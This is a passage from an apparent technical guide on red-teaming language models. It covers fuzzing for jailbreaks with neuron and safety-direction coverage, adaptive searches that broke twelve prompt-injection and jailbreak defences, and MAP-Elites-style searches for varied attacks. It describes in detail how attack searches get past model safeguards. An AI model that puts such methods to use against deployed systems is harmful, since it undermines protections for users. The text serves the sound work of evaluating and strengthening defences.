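The fuzzer then goes back to step 2. Keeping inputs that reach new code can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose a program crashes only when its input starts with four particular characters, which it checks one at a time. Each character has 256 possible values, so random guessing takes 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, tries on average. But as soon as the first character is right, the program runs a line of code it hasn't run before, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps that input. If each mutation of the latest kept input sets one of the four characters, chosen at random, to a random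 value, getting the next character right takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average, and getting all four right takes about 4,100.

Code coverage is a useful signal because a faulty line can't cause a failure until some input makes the program run it. Lines that no test has run are therefore places to look for bugs. *Fuzzwise* (2025) gives a language model a program with its covered and uncovered lines marked and asks for inputs likely to reach the uncovered ones.

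Code coverage doesn't work as a guide for fuzzing a neural network, which runs through the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. A greeting and a jailbreak use practically the same code, and only the numbers differ. One prompt would give close to 100% code coverage, so testers need a different measure.

### Fuzzing prompts

GPTFuzzer (Yu et al., 2023) applied the fuzzing loop to jailbreaks. It started from human-written templates with a gap for a harmful question. It altered a template, inserted the harmful question, sent the prompt to the target and had a judge model score the response. It reached success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2, both long outdated, even when it started from templates that had failed.

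GPTFuzzer kept only mutants that succeeded, so it had no measure of coverage and discarded any that failed in a new and interesting way. Yu and colleagues noticed that choosing seeds by their past success could confine the search to descendants of one seed that succeeded early, so they added a selection rule that spreads the choices more widely. Against a robust target, hardly any mutants enter the pool, so the search stays close to its original seeds.

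*NeuronFuzz* (2026) replaces the judge's yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score. The fuzzer computes the score from a small set of neurons tied to the model's safety behaviour, and can do so before the target generates any text. The score lets the search build on partial progress, but it favours inputs that look likely to succeed as attacks rather than novel inputs.

Fuzzing also produces many false alarms. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) applied seven kinds of mutation to 97 harmful requests from a benchmark, producing 1,836 variants. It tested them on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which each refused more than 95% of the original requests, and did not use the models' responses as feedback. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases where a model refused the original but complied with a variant. People confirmed 19 of them. In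 the rest, the mutation had removed the harmful intent, the model hadn't really complied, or both. Across the 3,672 combinations of variant and model, the apparent failure rate was 8.5% and the confirmed rate was 0.5%.

That study measures coverage of the safety claims in the two companies' published system cards, rather than of anything inside the model. Prompts could test 29 of the 56 claims, and the benchmark's requests tested 17 of those. The other 12 are gaps, like uncovered lines of code, though deciding which prompt tests which claim takes judgement. For example, the researchers counted a list of slurs as evidence against a claim that came from a benchmark of questions about social bias.

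Coverage measures for agents can also count things such as the memory entries a test reaches. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) fuzzed agents that store information between conversations, and compared several ways of choosing which mutants to keep. On one dataset, random mutation found 12.7 distinct failures on average, keeping mutants that reached new memory entries found 27.7, and the paper's own method found 45.3 with the same number of runs. New memory entries were a helpful guide, but not the best one. A language model working without guidance found 22.0, so some of the gain over random mutation may have come from better mutants.

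Counts of this kind can also approach their maximum too early. *FLARE* (2026) measures which behaviours a fuzzer has triggered in systems of several cooperating agents. Many current systems are so simple that ordinary use already triggers most of their basic behaviours, so high coverage of those behaviours doesn't show that a test was demanding.

### Counting active neurons

The usual substitute for code coverage looks inside the network. A neuron is a unit that outputs a number, its activation, for each input. Neuron coverage, which the testing tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold t:

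NC = |{i : aᵢ(x) > t for at least one test input x}| / N,

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x and N is the number of neurons. Take a network of five neurons and three prompts:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, prompt 1 covers A and E, so coverage is 40%. Prompt 2 adds C, which raises coverage to 60%, and prompt 3 adds nothing. A fuzzer would keep prompt 2 and discard prompt 3, even if prompt 3 were the only one close to a working jailbreak. With a threshold of 0.25, prompt 1 covers A, C and E. Now prompt 2 adds nothing and prompt 3 adds B, so the fuzzer would discard prompt 2 and keep prompt 3.

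The threshold matters as much on real models. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), the same test inputs covered 97% of the neurons in a Llama 2 model at a threshold of 0.25 and 37% at 0.75.

Researchers have proposed many variants. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by whether they can be computed on a large model.

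| Measure | What it counts | Practical on large models? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons activated above a threshold | Yes |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for some input | Yes |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Different sets of most active neurons | Yes |
| TensorFuzz coverage | Clusters of similar activations within a layer | Yes |
| Neural coverage (NLC) | How much the neurons in a layer vary, separately and together | Yes, without using the training data |
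| K-multisection coverage | Slices of each neuron's normal range that some input reaches | No |
| Boundary coverage | Activations above or below the neuron's normal range | No |
| Strong activation coverage | Activations above the neuron's normal range | No |

The last three need the normal range of every neuron, which means running the training data through the model. Storing the internal states for just 8,000 queries took Zhou and colleagues 5.2 terabytes. (Ren and colleagues did compute these measures on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but with a small reference dataset.)

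### Jailbreaks look different, but so does anything unusual

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 jailbreaks. Averaged over four models, the jailbreaks raised neuron coverage in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, by 15.2%, compared with 3.2% for the paraphrases. They also trained a classifier on the number of active neurons in each part of the model, which distinguished jailbreaks from normal questions with an average accuracy of 93.6% across three models.

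So the activations do contain information about whether a prompt is a jailbreak, but this doesn't show that coverage measures danger. A paraphrase adds very little new to a set of questions, while jailbreaks often use long templates unlike any ordinary question. The largest rise from jailbreaks in the study, 24%, came in Pythia-12B, which had no safety training and therefore no safeguards to get around. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates may explain part of the effect in such models.

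Some of the variants count even paraphrases as new coverage. Adding 500 paraphrases to a set of 1,500 prompts raised the number of top-k patterns by 33%, and so did adding 500 jailbreaks, because almost every prompt produced its own pattern.

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors or to novelty. They began with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. They then made small changes to the spelling or words to create two sets of texts to add to the originals. The changes in the first set caused the model to make a mistake, while similar changes in the second didn't. If coverage detected errors, adding the first set should have raised it much more than adding the second.

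Error-causing inputs raised coverage only slightly more than harmless changes did. The study reports a difference of 0.32%, although one passage of the results gives 0.28%. In the group of models that includes Llama, for example, strong activation coverage rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.6 with the harmful ones. Most of the increase came from adding new text of any kind.

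The measures were better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared sets of real texts with sets made by repeatedly making slight changes to a small sample, and the coverage figures ranked them correctly in 44 of 56 cases. The figures also correctly ranked sets by the balance of their categories in 30 of 33 cases. A team with a large pile of generated prompts could therefore use neuron coverage to check whether many are near-copies.

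### A small gain in generated failures

Coverage might still help a fuzzer find failures, because a weak signal can add up over many rounds. Ren and colleagues tested this by generating 10,000 inputs from 1,000 seeds and keeping the mutants that raised coverage.

| Guidance | Error-causing inputs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
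| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The paper's summary gives the gain as 4.56%, but its introduction gives 3.35%. The results support 4.56, which is the difference in percentage points between random mutation and all three measures together. Nothing in the table matches 3.35. The gain amounts to 29% more failures than with random mutation, which is useful if the measures take little compute. Plain neuron coverage added only 15 inputs, which is well within what chance could produce.

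Zhou and colleagues ran a much smaller test with actual jailbreaks. GPT-4 rewrote five seed prompts over five rounds, and in each round the version that raised coverage most became the next seed. By the last round, 32 prompts had succeeded, compared with 12 when the next seed was chosen at random. All 250 prompts in each group descended from the same five seeds, so one lucky lineage could account for much of the difference. The target was also an old, small model, Llama 2 7B Chat.

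These experiments did not test jailbreaks with a proper control for novelty. Ren and colleagues had such a control but studied spelling and word changes, which are nothing like jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues studied jailbreaks without that control.

### RACC and coverage along safety directions

Most neuron activity in a language model is unrelated to safety, so counting every neuron obscures the relevant activity. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, narrowed the count to a few dimensions extracted from the model's reactions to harmful requests. They wanted a measure that would rise when testers added successful jailbreaks, but not when they reworded a prompt or added harmless ones.

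RACC has three stages. It begins with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts. The tester records each prompt's hidden state, a long list of numbers that a middle layer of the model outputs. Principal component analysis then finds the 64 directions along which these lists differ most. Wei and colleagues looked at the prompts that scored highest along individual directions and found that some directions matched recognisable subjects, such as weapons or self-harm.

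Next, the tester measures how far each test prompt extends along each direction:

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration set and vⱼ is direction j. In a toy model with only two numbers per hidden state, a prompt that differs from the average by (5, 5) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

The last stage turns these scores into six coverage figures. Three of them treat the directions separately:

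- the share of directions on which some prompt scores above a threshold (5 by default);
- the share that rank among the top two for some prompt;
- the share of intensity levels that the prompts reach, with ten levels per direction.

The other three measure combinations. The first is the share of pairs of directions that at least one prompt activates together, which resembles the pairwise coverage of a covering array. The 64 directions make 2,016 pairs, and a prompt that activates 24 of them covers 276 pairs, or 14%. The remaining two use calibration prompts sorted into 32 clusters. One counts the clusters that the test prompts fall into, and the other counts the clusters with a test prompt far from the centre.

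Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three models of about 7 billion parameters, using harmful requests from the SorryBench and ORBench benchmarks. They added different kinds of prompt to a base set and compared the average rise in the six figures with that in five neuron measures.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
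| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

RACC's clear advantage is its insensitivity to harmless prompts, which raised the neuron measures more than jailbreaks did. The exception was plain neuron coverage on SorryBench, which nothing could raise much because the base prompts had already activated 99% of the neurons. RACC was less impressive at separating jailbreaks from ordinary harmful requests. Jailbreaks raised RACC by only 1.9 percentage points more than the same number of ordinary harmful requests on SorryBench, and by 6.9 points more on ORBench.

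Even that modest gap is unreliable. When different settings were tested on one of the models, Vicuna, jailbreaks from SorryBench never raised five of the six coverage figures by more than ordinary harmful requests did. The paper's tables show this clearly, although its text describes the reverse. At a threshold of 8, for example, adding jailbreaks raised the share of activated directions by 3%, while adding additional harmful requests raised it by 38%.

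RACC is better supported as a way to check variety. Wei and colleagues built sets of 100 prompts from 2, 5 or 10 categories of harm. Going from 2 categories to 10 raised RACC by 52% and the neuron measures by 1%. RACC also helped choose prompts from a mixed pool in which 70% of the attempts had failed. Taking half the batches in order of added coverage yielded 110 to 115 successful attacks with RACC, depending on which of its figures set the order, compared with 89 with the neuron measures.

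RACC only has to run each prompt through the model once, without generating or judging a response, so a team with a small budget could screen thousands of candidates and use its 200 trials on a varied selection.

### What the calibration set leaves out

RACC derives its directions from the harms in its calibration prompts. Wei and colleagues showed this by calibrating on two categories of harm at a time. Compared with a test set from the same two categories, one that shared a single category scored 10% lower, and one that shared neither scored 25% lower. A red team that calibrated on violence and weapons would therefore get a low score for a thorough set of phishing tests. More worryingly, it could get a high score for tests that left out fraud, because its calibration prompts left out fraud too.

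The calibration set also has to be large enough. With only 10 prompts, jailbreaks from SorryBench raised the average on Vicuna by 0.7%, less than the 1.7% from ordinary harmful requests. With 100 prompts, jailbreaks raised it by 10.2% and ordinary harmful requests by 5.8%.

Because the calibration set contains only harmful prompts, the directions mainly describe how harmful prompts differ from one another and don't necessarily separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues looked for the prompt that added most to each of the six figures. For the figure based on pairs of directions, it was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers. That question activated 24 directions at once, although a good answer to it would harm nobody.

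### What a coverage percentage supports

If 200 prompts activate 60% of a model's neurons at a threshold of 0.5, the team can't conclude that it has found 60% of the model's weaknesses, or that activating the other 40% of neurons would reveal more. Code coverage is more informative, because tests cannot have exposed a bug in a line they never ran. An inactive neuron doesn't identify a similar gap in testing, since a model's behaviour depends on many neurons together and a jailbreak may use only neurons that ordinary prompts already activate.

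Low coverage is still a reason to check whether the prompts are too alike, but high coverage shows little until the team has tried to raise it with harmless material. If 50 recipes and travel questions add as much coverage as 50 new attacks, the measure is tracking novelty.

As with other adaptive methods, the share of successful trials in a fuzzing run doesn't estimate the failure rate across the attack space. Keeping novel mutants can even make it too low, by spending trials on strange inputs that were never going to work. To see the effect, the team can give random mutation of the same seeds an equal number of trials, have people confirm the successes in both groups, and compare the rates. (How quickly new failures are still turning up also helps in estimating how many remain undiscovered.)

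Neuron coverage and RACC both require the model's internal activations, which a company can read from its own model but an outside tester using GPT-5.5 or Claude through an interface cannot. The tester could select prompts on an open model and run them on the closed one. *NeuronFuzz* found that templates optimised on one model often worked on others, including commercial ones. This approach may therefore well produce useful attacks, but the coverage figure would still describe the open model. Wei and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and leave open whether RACC works on frontier models. For a closed target, the team can only count what it can observe from outside, such as documented safety claims, tools the agent has called or memory entries the agent has used.

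## Searching for attacks against one target

An adversarial search keeps the attacks that came closest to achieving the goal, revises them and tries again, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that trigger new behaviour. An attack developed this way, using the target's responses, is an *adaptive attack*. Searching finds weaknesses that a fixed library of attacks misses, but the results are harder to interpret.

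### Propose, test, score and revise

The searcher proposes attacks, runs them on the target, scores the responses and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) finds that most adaptive attacks on language models follow this loop, whether a program or a person carries it out.

Lin and colleagues divide an automated search into three parts. The state space is everything the searcher may try, such as whole prompts or short strings added to a fixed request. The search goal determines what counts as progress. The search operation turns one attempt into the next. To attack the phishing chatbot, a team might search all messages of up to 300 words for one that produces a usable phishing email. After each failed attempt, a second model might rewrite the message based on the chatbot's refusal.

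When nearly every attempt fails, a yes-or-no verdict gives a search little guidance, as in fuzzing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a critic model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Other searches optimize a proxy for success, such as the probability that the target starts to comply.

The search will also exploit any flaw in the score. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker model learned to repeat a string many times, which earned high scores without revealing a real weakness. They therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

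### How much access and how many trials a search needs

Gradient-guided search requires access to the model's weights. A gradient estimates how changing each part of the input would affect the score, which helps the searcher choose what to replace. GCG normally runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each, for a total of 256,000 evaluations to optimize an added string of 20 tokens. Each evaluation takes less compute than a full trial because the model doesn't have to write a response. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable on language models because text changes in discrete steps and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect.

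AI agents can improve these methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly wrote and tested new gradient-guided algorithms, starting from 33 existing ones. Their best algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful requests past an open safety filter from OpenAI, while the best existing method got 48% past it with the same limit on compute.

Model-guided search needs only the target's responses, so an outside tester can use it on a closed model. *MAD-MAX* (Schoepf, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) averaged 10.9 tries per goal on two now-outdated models and succeeded on 97% of the goals, compared with 23.3 tries and 66% for the older method TAP. Its search started from a library of known attack styles, combined them and discarded near-duplicates before running the rest. Each try also took two calls to an evaluator model, one to check that the prompt was on topic and one to score the response.

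Human red teamers need no more access to the target than a model-guided search does, but they are slower and cost more. Lin and colleagues find that attacks written by people tend to be more varied, while automated searches are more systematic and easier to scale.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published tests of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had tested their defences with fixed attacks or weak searches and reported attack success rates near zero.

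The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office or travel tasks while reading material that contains hostile instructions. They compared the benchmark's standard attack with a model-guided search of up to 800 tries per scenario, across 80 scenarios. Each table cell shows the percentage of scenarios in which the standard attack worked, then the percentage in which the search worked.

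| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 / 100 | 0 / 75 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21 / 95 | 0 / 69 |
| Protect AI | Screens text for attacks | 15 / 90 | 0 / 81 |
| PromptGuard | Screens text for attacks | 26 / 94 | 0 / 75 |
| Model Armor | Screens text for attacks | 28 / 90 | 0 / 56 |
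| PIGuard | Screens text for attacks | 0 / 71 | 0 / 49 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 |

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't measure whether any of the defences helped. Results from the search, however, suggest that Spotlighting and PIGuard made GPT-5 Mini harder to attack. PIGuard also cut Gemini's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

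The eighth defence tested on AgentDojo was MetaSecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injected instructions. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the search reached 96%. For the other four defences, the researchers mainly used an attacker model trained during the attack. Against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, it succeeded on 98% of goals, and a gradient-guided search reached 96%. The attacker model succeeded on 100% of goals against the retrained models Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel, which tests whether incoming text disrupts a hidden task, had reportedly missed almost no attacks, but the attacker could still make the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

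Knowing how a defence works helped the attacker. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and 95% with it.

Among successful searches, the median number of tries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the automated search attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. Part of the gap arises because many people attacked each scenario but the search ran only once. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of two runs would succeed in 1 − 0.31² ≈ 90% of them. But if the search always failed in the same scenarios, a second run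 would add nothing. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

These results don't show that every defence fails. The study left out systems that plan all their actions before reading outside text, because most of the chosen attacks would have been certain to fail against them. Such systems can handle only some kinds of task. Newer models have also since replaced the ones tested. But the comparison with the developers' own figures still holds, and it shows that a success rate near zero may be due more to weak attacks than to a strong defence.

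### Why the 81% is a fair measurement

The earlier example of attacks tailored to an agent comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute) first published in January 2025. CAISI staff worked with red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute to attack an AgentDojo agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the standard attacks well.

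The team developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in Workspace, AgentDojo's office environment, then ran them on held-out user tasks. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

Testing on held-out tasks guards against the winner's curse because those tasks had no influence on how the team wrote the attacks. The team split the tasks at random, so the result is also a fair estimate of how well the attacks work on similar tasks.

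*Claudini* shows how misleading development results can be. The researchers optimised each algorithm on a single request and measured its loss, which falls as the attack gets closer to forcing the desired output. The best existing algorithm had a lower loss than the agents' best algorithm on that request (0.02 compared with 0.13), but a much higher loss on the held-out requests (0.91 compared with 0.23).

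Choosing a winner by its held-out results brings back some of the bias. The 80% in *Claudini* is slightly inflated because it comes from whichever of a run's 100 algorithms had the highest success rate on the held-out requests. If CAISI also chose its strongest attack this way, its 81% is a little too high, but the bias could hardly explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

The 81% applies to new user tasks in one environment and on one model. CAISI found that the attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so they did not depend on the details of Workspace. The figure doesn't measure how well they would work on a different model.

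A team with 200 trials could use 150 to develop an attack and then run the finished version once on each of 50 new goals. If the attack's true success rate were 80%, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points. The team should report the 150 development trials as part of the effort the attack requires, since an attacker would have to make them too.

### What a success or a failure shows

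A confirmed successful attack proves that the target can fail, but not that it is weaker than another model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models. They broke every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

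The share of successful trials in a search is a poor measure of how vulnerable the target is. Suppose the team runs all 200 trials on one phishing goal. The first 149 fail, the 150th works, and the team uses the other 50 on small variations of it, 40 of which also work. That makes 41 successes in 200 trials, or 20.5%. If the team had stopped at its first success, the rate for the same chatbot would have been 1 in 150, or 0.7%.

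In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, attempts on five of six models succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that blocks suspicious text shouldn't make attacks easier, so the more likely explanation is that participants behaved differently in the two challenges. The contest also rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, which would raise the success rate.

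The success rate of a search doesn't estimate the average success rate over the attack space or the risk in ordinary use, where users don't revise a request 150 times. People who copy a successful attack don't have to repeat the search, so estimating their success rate requires fresh trials of the finished attack.

A failed search shows only that this searcher did not find a working attack within its budget. The earlier formula for the probability of missing every failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, assumes the trials are independent random draws, but a search's attempts resemble one another. Two hundred failed revisions of one idea may be no more informative than a few random attacks. People broke all nine of the shared scenarios in which the automated search by Nasr and colleagues had failed.

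This matters more as models become harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the result would rule out a success rate above about 2.3% on similar scenarios, but only for the same attacker with the same budget. Willison (2026), a software developer, makes the same point about a system that withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. He accepts that newer models are much harder to attack, but advises against using them where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

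### Plotting success against trials spent

A single success rate doesn't show how much effort the search took. A curve of success against budget does, by plotting Success@K for every K up to the limit. To draw it, the team records the try on which each goal first succeeded. Suppose the team searches for attacks on 10 goals with up to 20 tries each, and four succeed, on tries 1, 3, 9 and 17. The curve is at 10% after one try, 20% after five, 30% after ten and 40% after twenty.

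The median number of tries an attack needs should include the scenarios in which the search failed. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 tries to the first success, counting only the scenarios in which the search succeeded. Those were 47% of all scenarios, so the median across all of them was more than 800 tries.

The team also can't predict the success rate over many attempts from the rate on the first. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would have reached 79%. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others, or that many attempts failed for the same reason. With safeguards, the success rate within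 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

The success rate takes more tries to level off on more robust targets. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested 50 goals and, within 10 tries, succeeded on all of them against the small model Qwen3-8B and on 96% of them against Llama 3.1 70B. Allowing 20 tries added almost nothing against these two models, but stronger models took more tries.

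The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort when comparing people with programs, because a person may spend an hour on one attempt. A useful report also gives the hours worked, the compute used, the attacker's access and the number of separate runs. If two runs of the same search give very different curves, the team should show both.

### Testing the search on known flaws

If an attack's success rate levels off at 10%, the target may be robust or the search may be stuck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide written mainly for image classifiers, recommends checking that the search has run long enough by doubling the number of iterations and seeing whether the success rate still rises. A stuck search will also pass this check, so the guide suggests trying the attack on defences that others have already broken, or on models with deliberate flaws.

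*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turned the second suggestion into a formal test. The test modifies each classifier so that every test image has at least one small change that would fool it, then runs the original evaluation's attack. To pass, the attack must find such a change for at least 95% of the images. The attacks from 11 of 13 published evaluations failed.

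One attack found only 4% of the planted flaws. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the evaluation code, fixed it and ran the attack for more steps. The attack then found every planted flaw. On the original classifier, it reduced accuracy under attack from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

A planted flaw must be hard enough to find, so the test also included a random search with about the same number of tries. In one case random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy and a weak attack passed. Another flawed evaluation passed because its attack worked properly but the evaluators had used it incorrectly. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that an evaluation is good. An attack that fails the test can still be useful, since four improved attacks fell short of 95% but broke the defences they targeted.

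A red team could adapt this test to its chatbot. A colleague outside the search team makes ten copies of the chatbot, each of which complies with phishing requests under a different hidden condition, such as a particular language, and confirms that each flaw works. The team then runs its usual search on every copy with 20 tries each. If the search finds three of the ten flaws and random attacks also find three, the search is no better than guessing. If random attacks find nine, the flaws are too easy to find for a useful test.

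The team can't use the share of planted flaws that the search finds to correct the result on the real chatbot, because natural flaws may be easier or harder to find. The share is also imprecise with only ten copies, since finding three is compatible with a true detection rate from 7% to 65%. The test would use another 200 trials, so the team could run it when adopting a search method and again whenever the chatbot's defences change substantially.

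## Searching for many different kinds of attack

A search against one target tends to stay with the first approach that works. In the earlier example, all 41 successes were versions of one phishing attack, so they revealed only one weakness. A *quality-diversity* search looks for a working attack of each kind, so it can give developers different weaknesses to fix.

### One attack per cell

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the most widely used method, MAP-Elites. The user first chooses *descriptors*, the features that separate one kind of solution from another, and divides them into a grid of cells. An engineer might look for the fastest robot of each height and weight. A red team might look for the most effective attack for each technique and goal category. The search then works as follows:

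1. The team puts some starting attacks in the grid.
2. The search picks one of the attacks in the grid at random and changes it.
3. It runs the new attack on the target, and a judge scores the response.
4. If the new attack's cell is empty, or holds an attack with a lower score, the new attack takes the cell. Otherwise the search discards it.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out. The attack in each cell is its *elite*, and the whole grid is the *archive*. The original method changes a solution and then checks which cell it belongs to. Red-teaming versions usually choose the cell first and have a language model rewrite the attack to fit it.

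In the running example, 20 techniques and 10 goal categories make a grid of 200 cells. Take a corner of it, with scores from 0 to 10:

| | Fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 6 | 3 |
| Slang | empty | 5 |

On the first trial, the search rewrites the role-play fraud attack in slang. The result scores only 2, but the search keeps it because its cell was empty. On the second, the search turns the slang fraud attack into a slang hacking attack, which scores 4 and is discarded because the attack already in that cell scores 5. On the third, it adapts the role-play fraud attack to hacking. The result scores 8 and replaces the attack in that cell, which scored 3.

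MAP-Elites keeps the attack that scored 2, though an ordinary search would have dropped it. The attack is the best of its kind so far, and a weak attack in one cell can lead to a strong one in another. In a test on small neural networks, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of several elites and found that it often ran through distant parts of the grid. In the same test, MAP-Elites also found a better single network than an evolutionary search that aimed only for the highest score.

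### How far 200 trials go

With 200 cells and 200 trials, the team can try one attack in each cell, but then it has no trials left to improve any of the attacks. If the search picks cells at random, only about 53 cells get more than one trial, so there is almost no selection between attacks in the same cell.

Published searches use far more trials per cell. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to jailbreaks, using a grid of 10 attack styles by 10 risk categories. They ran 2,000 rounds of 16 or 32 prompts (the paper gives both figures) and discarded about a quarter of the prompts before testing, which leaves roughly 240 to 490 trials per cell. *T-MAP* (2026), which attacks agents that use tools, used 300 prompts for 64 cells, or about five per cell, which is closer to a modest budget.

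A team with 200 trials should therefore use a coarser grid. Five families of techniques and four groups of goals make 20 cells, which allows ten trials per cell.

### Whether borrowing between cells helps

Rainbow Teaming's main targets were four small models that are now outdated. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the 100 kept prompts worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Success rates were also at least 90% on the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. On Llama 2 7B, the method beat two simpler variants of itself, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that changed prompts only within their own cells.

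Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, in which a second model refines prompts for one goal at a time, on the 100 JailbreakBench goals. Both methods used the same model to write prompts, with PAIR producing 2,000 and Rainbow Teaming 1,000. A prompt counted as successful if any of four responses to it was harmful. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 goals and PAIR on 11 according to one judge, but on only 7 and 1 according to JailbreakBench's own judge. Rainbow Teaming did better under both judges, but the number of weaknesses it found depended heavily on the judge. Its prompts also shared less wording with one another than PAIR's did.

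*T-MAP* gives a clearer comparison on a newer target, GPT-5-mini, in five environments that include email and a web browser. An attack counted as fully realised only if the agent carried out the harmful task with its tools.

| Method | Cells with a fully realised attack | Different tool sequences that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| New prompts each time | 10.0% | 6.0 |
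| Refining each cell's own prompt | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Adapting prompts from other cells, as in Rainbow Teaming | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 21.8 |

All methods except the first had 300 prompts per environment. Adapting prompts from other cells succeeded twice as often as refining each cell separately. T-MAP adds a language model that analyses why earlier attacks worked or failed, and a record of which tool-to-tool steps have succeeded. Without that record, its success rate fell by about 13 percentage points. These additions need extra model calls, so methods with the same number of prompts don't necessarily use the same amount of compute.

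### Coverage and the quality-diversity score

*Archive coverage* is the share of cells that hold an attack. The *quality-diversity score*, or QD-score, is the sum of the scores of all the attacks in the archive:

coverage = filled cells / all cells

QD-score = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ,

where m is the number of filled cells and f is the score of the attack in each. Coverage ignores scores, so a cell counts as filled even if its attack failed.

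Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used both measures on a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles. Their method, QDRT, trains four attacker models and gives each its own set of styles. They compared it with Rainbow Teaming, with a successor called Ruby Teaming that remembers earlier successes, and with two ways of training a single attacker. REINFORCE rewards only success, while GFlowNets also encourages variety. All methods had the same number of evaluations, and each score is a probability between 0 and 1 that the response is unsafe, so the maximum QD-score is 154. These are the averages of five runs on Llama 3.1 8B, with the last column worked out from the other two:

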